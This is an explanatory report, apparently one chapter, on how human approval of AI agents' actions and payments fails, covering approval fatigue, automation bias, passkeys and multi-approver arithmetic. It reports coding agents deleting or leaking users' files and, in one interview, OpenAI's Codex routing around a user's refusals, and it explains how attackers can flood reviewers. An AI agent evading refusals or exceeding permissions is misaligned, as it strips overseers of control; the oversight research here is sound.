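An average false match rate can greatly understate the risk from people who resemble the approver. In the DHS trial, the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher for people of similar demographics than for randomly chosen pairs, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. A rate of 1 in 10,000 against random strangers would become roughly 1 in 900. A company should ask for results against similar-looking impostors, particularly if an approver's relatives work there.

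False rejections can also affect some people more than others. If a face system repeatedly rejects one manager, that manager will start using the fallback, or colleagues will stop sending them requests. A quorum of two from four then depends on three people. Other managers can't use a particular biometric at all, for example because of worn fingerprints or an injury. NIST requires a non-biometric option, which should be as strong as the biometric one. A hardware key with a PIN is suitable, but an emailed code would give attackers an easier way in.

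A company can cancel and replace a stolen passkey in minutes, but it can't replace a manager's stolen face data. This is another reason to keep templates on each person's own device. NIST treats biometric data as sensitive personal information and requires services to erase samples after use. However, a company can compare a returning manager with their original sample during recovery only if it has kept that sample. It should store the sample apart from the approval system and limit who can read it.

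### Compared with passwords and one-time codes

Passwords and one-time codes are easy to replace after a leak, and they work for people who can't use a fingerprint reader. Their main weakness is phishing. A fake login page can collect an approver's password and code and immediately pass them to the real site. NIST classifies neither as phishing-resistant. A passkey's response works only for the real site's address, so the fake page gets nothing it can use.

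| Method | Can a fake website use what it captures? | Can the manager replace it? | Can a colleague approve with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they know it |
| One-time code | Yes, if it acts quickly | Yes | Yes, if the manager reads it out |
| Passkey with PIN | No | Yes | Yes, with the device and the PIN |
| Passkey with fingerprint | No | The key, but not the finger | Only through the PIN, an enrolled finger or a good fake |

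A passkey's protection against phishing comes from its cryptographic key, not the fingerprint that unlocks it, so a manager who uses a PIN instead keeps most of the benefit. The fingerprint mainly makes the key harder to lend and prevents a colleague from seeing the PIN as it is typed. A face check run on a server without a passkey lacks the phishing protection and adds the risk that an attacker injects video.

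For large payments, a passkey with a fingerprint or a strong PIN is better than a password with a one-time code. A company loses that advantage if it keeps the password and code as a backup, because an attacker can choose the backup.

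## Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they answer many approval requests. It is a common reason that managers approve payments without reading them, so a company can still pay a fraudster after registering its managers' keys in person and closing every weak backup. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell AI agents, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability of approval prompts.

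### Why people stop reading

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a gate that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the reviewer at the busier gate is probably approving out of habit, and a harmful request will go through with the rest. This gate looks safer only because a person sees more of what the agent does. The paper therefore treats human attention as a limited resource that the gate has to use carefully.

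Reading a request properly takes time and rarely has an obvious benefit. A finance manager may spend ten minutes finding the old contract and phoning the supplier to confirm that a payment is fine, when approving it in two seconds would have had the same result. A manager who approves a fraudulent payment that quickly may not find out until the real supplier complains weeks later, after several hundred more approvals that caused no trouble.

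Checking also delays the work, which matters most when the approver is the person waiting for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) quote a developer who complained, "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A second approver from another department has less reason to hurry, but still has their own work to do.

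### Rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

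*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to measure what changes when targets become rare. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not change reliably, but the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average. This is a very large shift, although the smaller studies reported the biggest shifts and may have inflated the average.

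Suppose a manager privately rates how suspicious each payment looks, from 0 to 10, and phones the supplier at 5 or above. After months without a fraud, the manager might phone only at 8 or above. A forged invoice rated 6 would then go through, even though the manager can still tell forged invoices from real ones as well as before. More training in spotting forgeries might do little to help, because the manager has stopped expecting them.

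*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people also look at fewer objects when targets are rare, and decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

Without feedback, managers never learn of their individual mistakes, but telling them how every payment turned out might make them even less suspicious. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after each decision whether they were right. Nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to see how rare the targets are.

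The percentages don't apply directly to approvals, because an approver reads text and can look things up. Most of the experiments included a target in 2% to 5% of the images. Fraudulent payments are probably rarer than that, which may make the problem worse, since the shift grew as the difference in frequency widened.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of approval prompts. Claude Code is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. The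 testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Their refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's AI reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed. If either could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than auto mode alone.

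Because the researchers knew which command was dangerous, they could measure a true catch rate, and with this many testers chance alone would move it by only about two percentage points. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted, and some may have assumed that a test environment could take the damage. People who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, though. The result is good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger among routine prompts, but it doesn't establish a catch rate for engineers protecting their own company's systems, let alone for finance managers.

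The fall from 17% to 5% may also reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quick to click from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain why five out of six testers approved the command early on. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their own work, or not understood the command.

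Anthropic published the results to support making auto mode the default on most of its plans, so it had an interest in the comparison. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but notes that the AI reviewer let 11% of the dangerous commands through and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about prompt injection.

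People did much better in studies where bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The table compares Yan's participants who approved every action individually with Anthropic's testers and with the volunteers who tested Hossain and colleagues' approval screens.

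| Study | Bad requests each person saw | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% to 76%, depending on the screen |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 14% |

The research on rare targets would predict this pattern. But the people, tasks and stakes also differed, so rarity may explain only part of the gap.

### Interpreting a 97% approval rate

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic suggests that many of them are clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because careful and careless reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose two managers each receive 1,000 payment requests, 10 of them fraudulent. One refuses all 10 frauds and 20 honest requests, while the other refuses 30 honest requests and approves every fraud. Both have approved 97%. A lower rate wouldn't necessarily show more care,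 since a manager who approved only 90% would be refusing at least 90 honest requests. To tell a careful manager from a careless one, the company needs to know which requests were fraudulent and what share of those each manager refused.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%. The higher rate could equally be due to better-behaved agents or less attentive users.

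Anthropic also compares permission requests with plans, which Claude Code can present for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently don't approve everything by reflex. However, a plan gives them more to disagree with. A developer might reject one because they prefer a different design, which is weak evidence that they would notice a dangerous command.

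### Users who switch the prompts off

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The rules are often broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off.

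In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied how coding agents damage or leak files. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly GitHub issues. In 158, the harm had already happened, while the rest demonstrated an attack or described a weakness. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

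Among the 207 reports of actual harm or a working attack, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the researchers could tell whether the user recovered, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

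Most of the failures at this step involved people who had removed the check rather than clicked carelessly. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Public reports over-represent dramatic failures and omit sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they can be used to identify causes but not to estimate how often agents do damage.

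A finance manager usually can't switch off a company's payment gate, so the easiest way for a tired manager to clear the requests is to approve them without reading them.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 to see whether the patterns were more widespread. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

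About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. But one interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work described reading nothing and shipping it once it passed a test.

Salerno and colleagues warn against software that learns from past approvals what to allow in future. Someone who has clicked "allow" forty times may have been tired or rushed, and software that treats those clicks as a preference could keep allowing actions that the person never considered carefully.

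These are volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour. The 48% who said they read carefully aren't directly comparable with the 14% catch rate among Anthropic's testers, who were different people. Still, the gap suggests that a company should test its approvers instead of asking them how careful they are.

### The Uber breach and number matching

Attackers can also cause fatigue on purpose. In September 2022 an attacker logged in to a contractor's account at the ride-hailing company Uber. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought the password after malware infected the contractor's personal device. Logging in also required the contractor's approval. Each attempt sent the contractor a request, and the attacker kept trying until the contractor accepted one. InfoQ (2022) reports that the attacker also posed as Uber's IT staff.

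CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency, uses the terms "MFA fatigue" (for multi-factor authentication) and "push bombing" for sending someone repeated login requests until they approve one. The attack works because one mistaken approval lets the attacker in, however many requests the person has already refused. If a person has a 2% chance of accepting any single request, and the chances are independent, 50 requests give the attacker a 64% chance of getting in (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

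With number matching, the login page displays a number that the user has to type into the phone app. Because the contractor had not tried to log in, they would have had no number to type and could not have approved the request with one tap. An attacker posing as IT staff could still call the user and read out the number. CISA (2022) recommends number matching as an interim measure for organizations that cannot yet use phishing-resistant login.

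Number matching gives less protection when managers approve an agent's payments, because they expect to approve requests that somebody else started. A payment gate could instead require the manager to type the last four digits of the supplier's account number from the contract on file. This would prevent a reflexive tap and could expose a changed account, as long as the manager didn't copy the digits from the approval screen.

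An attacker who controls an agent could flood its reviewers in the same way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Researchers have run experiments on two of the usual remedies, reducing the number of decisions and planting test requests. The evidence for rate limits, lockouts and rotation is indirect.

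Microsoft argued in the same US consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Yan's experiment partly tested this. One group approved all 18 actions individually. For a second group, an AI model allowed 8 actions automatically and sent the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went beyond the instructions. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

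| How the group approved actions | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Every action individually | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI model allowed some automatically | 10.0 | 54% |
| Participants set standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions. The group with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted. But participants finished the study in about 11 minutes, which is too little time for much fatigue to build up. Yan also recruited extra people separately for the third group, so assignment was not fully random. Cutting requests from five hundred a day to five could still help.

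Zhong and colleagues tried combining many small decisions into one. Their system, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes in a staging area until the user reviews them together. On 112 routine tasks, it reduced Claude Code's interruptions from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, with about the same success rate. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes stayed in staging, where a user could reject them. A script answered the prompts in these tests, and the interruption count excluded the final review. The results therefore show that users would face fewer interruptions, but not that they would review the changes better.

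A finance department could similarly let managers approve forty month-end payments at once. But one wrong account number among forty would still be rare and easy to miss, so the approval gate should at least list new and recently changed accounts first.

### Planted test requests

Many countries require airport security to insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) studied this idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Each student completed two sets of 250 real searches, with a T in 10% of the searches in each set. About half the students also received 50 planted targets in one set, and in that set they found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of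 target, the detection rate for the kind planted more often rose from 70.5% to 78.9%.

Planting only one kind of target made people no better at finding the other kind. A company that plants only payments with changed account numbers should therefore expect little improvement in how well its reviewers spot inflated amounts.

Planted targets helped even without feedback, but Becker and colleagues still recommend telling people immediately when they miss one. This is compatible with Caruso and colleagues' finding about feedback, because feedback on planted targets alone makes targets seem more common, whereas feedback on every decision reminds people how rare they are.

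Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried to help people find rare targets. The only method that worked was showing people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Making people respond more slowly did not help, so a gate that disables its "Approve" button for a few seconds may achieve little. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases led to no more detections than having two people read each scan.

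Becker and colleagues planted one target for every five real searches. At that rate, a manager with 1,000 real payment requests would also receive 200 fake ones, adding to the workload that causes the fatigue. A company could plant far fewer and still measure its managers' catch rate, which can't be worked out from their approval rates. For example, a manager who approves 6 of 20 planted frauds has caught 70% of them. The gate must block every planted payment, even one with valid signatures.

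### Rate limits, lockouts and rotation

A rate limit caps how many requests an approver can receive in an hour or a day. It would have slowed the attacker at Uber, and it forces a company to decide which of an agent's actions a person should review. Requests above the limit must wait or fail, since otherwise an agent could bypass approval by sending too many. In Anthropic's tester study, even the testers who had seen few prompts caught only about one dangerous command in six, which suggests that a rate limit might help only modestly.

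A lockout stops a requester after repeated refusals. Claude Code applies one to its AI reviewer's decisions and returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic gives no figures for how much harm this prevents. In the Uber example, a limit of three refusals would cut the attacker's chance of success from 64% to about 6%. If a lockout suspends the approver's account, attackers could trigger it to keep a manager out, so it is safer to block the source of the requests.

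An agent may also look for another way to do what a person has refused. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues rejected several requests from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex then stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A payment gate should therefore block the outcome a person has refused, such as any payment to the suspicious account, and not only the one request.

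NIST recommends rotating approvers to make collusion harder. Rotation might also reduce fatigue, and the drop in Anthropic's catch rate after 50 prompts weakly supports short shifts. But short shifts won't undo habits that approvers have built up over months, and a manager new to the job may not notice that a regular supplier's account number has changed.

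## Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. Even a well-rested manager with only one request to answer may approve a fraudulent payment because the agent that proposed it is usually right. This bias may be one reason five of six testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command early in the session, when they had answered few prompts. Sending approvers fewer requests does little if they simply trust the agent.

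Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s. An error of omission happens when people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. Suppose the accounts-payable agent normally warns managers when a supplier's bank details have changed. If it misses a change, a manager who relies on the warnings may approve the payment without looking at the account number.

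People make an error of commission when they follow an automated recommendation without checking it or despite contradictory information. The manager would make this error by approving the $480,000 payment to the new account while the supplier's contract, open on the desk, listed a different account.

Whole organizations can make errors of commission. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran branches. The system did not use AI. The Post Office accepted its figures despite substantial evidence of errors, and so came to the unlikely conclusion that hundreds of branch managers were thieves.

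### An experiment with an imperfect aid

Skitka and her colleagues asked 80 students to complete eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the map and gauges were always accurate, so they could check any message by looking at another part of the screen.

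Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, out of six | 3.92 | No directives to follow |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

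The aid improved overall performance, so relying on it was reasonable. Subtracting the third row from the fourth shows that students with the aid handled about 11 more of the ordinary events correctly, but about 6 fewer of the 12 where the aid failed. That is a net gain if every event matters equally. For a payment gate it could be a large net loss, because the gate exists to catch the few bad requests, and one fraudulent payment may cost more than an agent saves in a year.

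The students underestimated the aid's reliability. They thought its directives were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong ones. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them hand over responsibility for watching the map and gauges. A manager can likewise know that the agent makes mistakes and still treat checking the account number as the agent's job.

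### Why experience and reminders do not remove it

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that attention plays a central role. People monitor an automated system less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. The joystick task competed for attention because it needed constant corrections, while the gauges mostly stayed in their normal range. A finance manager's own work also competes with approval requests.

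This helps explain why Parasuraman and Manzey found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and why simple practice did not overcome it. Someone who works with a good agent for a year mostly learns that its proposals are right and that checking them finds no errors. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot, which still required the driver to pay attention. Kahn and colleagues quote an email in which he said he became so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while busy with emails and calls.

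Experience with the task can give some protection. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

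*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation of decisions in breast imaging, found a much larger benefit from training. The odds that an AI estimate would sway the more senior trainees were about a tenth of those for the junior ones. The study had just 20 trainees, so the size of that difference is very uncertain. A company should still prefer approvers who know suppliers and payments well, but it shouldn't assume that seniority protects them from automation bias.

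Reminders to check an automated aid's directives have been less effective. In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka told some that they could verify the directives and others that they must. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive. Neither the stricter instruction nor the prompt significantly reduced the number of wrong directives they followed. A line on the approval screen saying "Please review carefully" will probably do no better, since it gives the manager no extra time and doesn't identify anything specific to check.

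### Doctors with wrong AI advice

Recent medical trials test people who have time to think and no controls to operate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They were free to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

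Doctors whose ChatGPT recommendations contained no errors averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). This difference probably understates the harm in the cases with errors, because it also includes the three unaltered cases. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it scored about 62% on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the errors may have been larger.

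However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so some of the difference could be the loss of useful help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice, so it led some of them away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

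The course may also have reduced the doctors' errors without eliminating them, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It shows that after 20 hours of general training, a hospital or a finance department would still need to guard against wrong recommendations.

### Judging plausible code

Software reviewers face a task closer to approving an agent's action, because they have to decide whether an AI system's output is correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program's result meets a condition. Each programmer saw ten short programs and judged whether the AI-written assertion for each was correct.

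The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. One incorrect assertion looked like a sensible test of a program that finds the numbers two lists have in common, but it rejected a right answer whenever a shared number appeared more than once in the first list. In follow-up sessions, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud and often compared parts of the assertion with the program's written description. Programmers who check this way can miss a mistake if every part seems to match, just as a manager who ticks off the payee, amount and invoice number can miss a fraud.

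This experiment measured how well people spot mistakes in AI output. It did not test whether they would have been more sceptical of a human colleague's work. Some reviewers are biased against AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. Some participants switched to the human-written fix, regardless of technical merit, after learning that an AI system had written the one they had picked.

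Labelling every request "proposed by AI" might therefore make some approvers more suspicious without making them better at telling legitimate requests from bad ones. An approver who distrusts the agent in general will delay legitimate payments, and could still approve a fraudulent one that a colleague appears to have requested.

### What a fluent explanation does

Approvers may believe an agent's explanation of why a supplier changed banks because it is well written. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which people mistook fluent writing or citations for signs of accuracy. Experienced developers used similar shortcuts with coding agents, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

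A bad explanation can make an approver more likely to be wrong and more confident. Kaufman and Murali tested explanations by adding comments to some of the assertions. Overall, the comments did not improve the programmers' judgments. Comments that misdescribed the assertion reduced the odds of a correct judgment by 42% compared with accurate comments. They also raised the programmers' confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment.

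People who trust a tool more don't always follow it more often, though. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), 34 participants reported more trust in a tool when it explained more, but their trust did not correlate with whether they followed its recommendations. They followed it most often when it gave moderate explanations. The experiment did not compare correct recommendations with flawed ones, so it can't show whether explanations help people catch errors.

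The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. One group worked without AI. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis.

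Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors, but their other results make that less certain. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a bare answer, so the doctors who saw its reasoning also got somewhat better advice. Their advantage remained in a statistical model that adjusted for this difference, but not when the researchers looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong.

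The radiologists' answers to the cases GPT-4 got wrong also cast doubt on the explanation:

| Type of AI advice | How often the radiologist gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 63% to 80%, for the first item on the list |

Radiologists were not noticeably better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis when it came with step-by-step reasoning than when it came alone. They did much worse with a ranked list of diagnoses, perhaps because they assumed somebody had already ruled out the alternatives. An agent that lists three innocent reasons for a changed account number, starting with a merger, could have the same effect on a manager.

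*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research that may reconcile these findings. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. An explanation such as "The supplier has moved to a new bank following a restructuring" sounds reasonable but gives the manager nothing to check. The manager can verify "The contract lists an account ending in 4471 and the invoice lists one ending in 9020" in a minute by opening the contract instead of relying on the agent's summary of it.

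*Augmentation or erosion* says that fluency itself could plausibly make automation bias worse, but that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for measures that make people think before they accept an answer. One such measure is asking people to record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this reduces over-reliance, but the research it draws on is about AI-assisted decisions in general, not approval gates.

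This remedy is awkward to apply to an approval request, because the manager already knows from the request that the agent wants to pay. The gate can still hide the details until the manager enters the supplier's account number from the contract, which also guards against reflexive approval. If that number differs from the one in the request, the gate should hold the payment until somebody explains the difference.

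Holding the payment matters because people sometimes revise their first answers for poor reasons. The participants who abandoned a security fix had already chosen it, but changed their minds when they learned that AI had written it. A manager who enters the right account number might also change their mind after reading a persuasive explanation.

Answering a question first also works only if the approver can answer it. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that many remedies depend on users knowing when a task is beyond them, and that work just outside their field can seem familiar. A finance manager may feel able to judge a change to the payment database because the request mentions suppliers and invoices.

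### Putting the contrary evidence in view

If approvers make mistakes mainly because they don't look at other information, showing it to them should help. Skitka tested this with 70 students who imagined flying an aircraft with one failing engine. The computer reported that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges indicated that the second was failing. Each of 18 questions stated how reliable the two sources were and asked which engine the student would shut down, with the reliability figures varying across questions.

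The students showed no overall preference for the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01, and most students followed whichever source was more reliable. This suggests that the wrong responses in the flight simulation came from failing to check the gauges rather than from seeing and dismissing them. But the students were answering a questionnaire that described the conflict and gave the odds that each source was right, and a real manager has no such figures for the agent and the supplier's contract.

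A trusted display could at least show the old and new account numbers side by side, with the date of the change and the name of whoever entered it, but that won't always be enough. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, some unsafe requests, such as sending data to a forbidden recipient, were recognizable from the proposed action alone. Volunteers who could see both the action and the user's original restriction still approved 7 of 40 such requests with the best screen and 10 of 40 with the full log.

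The extra evidence did improve understanding. Volunteers correctly answered 57% of questions about the situation with only a short description and 82% with the best screen. Their reported workload also rose, from 27 to 43. Hossain and colleagues cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a design that helped people find errors in an agent's work faster also gave them false confidence.

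Another approach is to show how doubtful each recommendation is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 doctors trained to use AI. Each diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on its average rating from three AI models from different families.

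Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is the most direct evidence that a change to the screen can reduce the harm from wrong advice, although the true benefit could be small. The same doctors saw both the traffic light and the accuracy figure, so the trial can't separate their effects. Half the recommendations were wrong, so there were many errors to flag. In an accounts office, almost every light would be green, and managers might start relying on the light as they had relied on the agent.

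### Training about specific errors

General warnings did little in Skitka's second experiment, but one group of students received training that explained errors of omission and commission, how they happen, and how to prevent each one. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The experiment also compared pairs of students with students working alone.

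A reduction of about a third is worthwhile, but the trained students still followed more than two of the six wrong directives. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means "eliminate". Equivalent training for finance managers would use past cases in which an agent proposed a wrong account, and have them practise finding the document that showed the account was wrong.

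The training did not reduce errors of omission. When a warning is missing, nothing prompts people to remember what they learned, as a wrong directive can. A company should therefore not rely on the manager's memory to catch these errors. Its payment gate can compare every account number with the supplier's record and display any change, even if the agent did not mention it.

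## The arithmetic of several approvers

Even with training and better screens, approvers miss some harmful requests, so a company may hope a second approver will refuse what the first one misses. How much a second approver helps depends on each approver's catch rate, whether they miss the same requests, and what the gate does when they disagree.

### When everyone must agree

Let q be one approver's catch rate, the share of harmful requests that person refuses. Each approver then misses a harmful request with probability 1 − q. If n approvers must all agree and they judge independently, the request gets through only if all n miss it. The group's catch rate is therefore:

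1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two such testers would catch 1 − 0.864² = 25.4%, three would catch 35.5%, and five would catch 51.9%. It would take 16 to pass 89%, the share that Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked on its own. If each approver caught 90%, an illustrative figure for a careful person, two would catch 99%.

Raising one inattentive approver's catch rate to 50% would therefore help a company about as much as adding four more people like that one. The 13.6% figure was measured in only one group doing one task. People in Yan's experiment approved 40%, 46% or 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, depending on the set-up. If two of them had to approve each action and decided independently, 16%, 21% or 45% of those actions would have been approved.

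### When approvers miss the same requests

Two managers who read the same misleading summary may both miss the same fraud. The correlation between their misses, written ρ, measures this. It is 0 if one manager's miss says nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same requests. Writing p for the miss rate 1 − q, the probability that both miss is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.864 and ρ = 0.5, the formula gives 0.746 + 0.059 = 0.805, so the pair catches 19.5% instead of 25.4%. Subtracting this result from p gives the second approver's contribution, (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves what the second approver adds, however good the two are.

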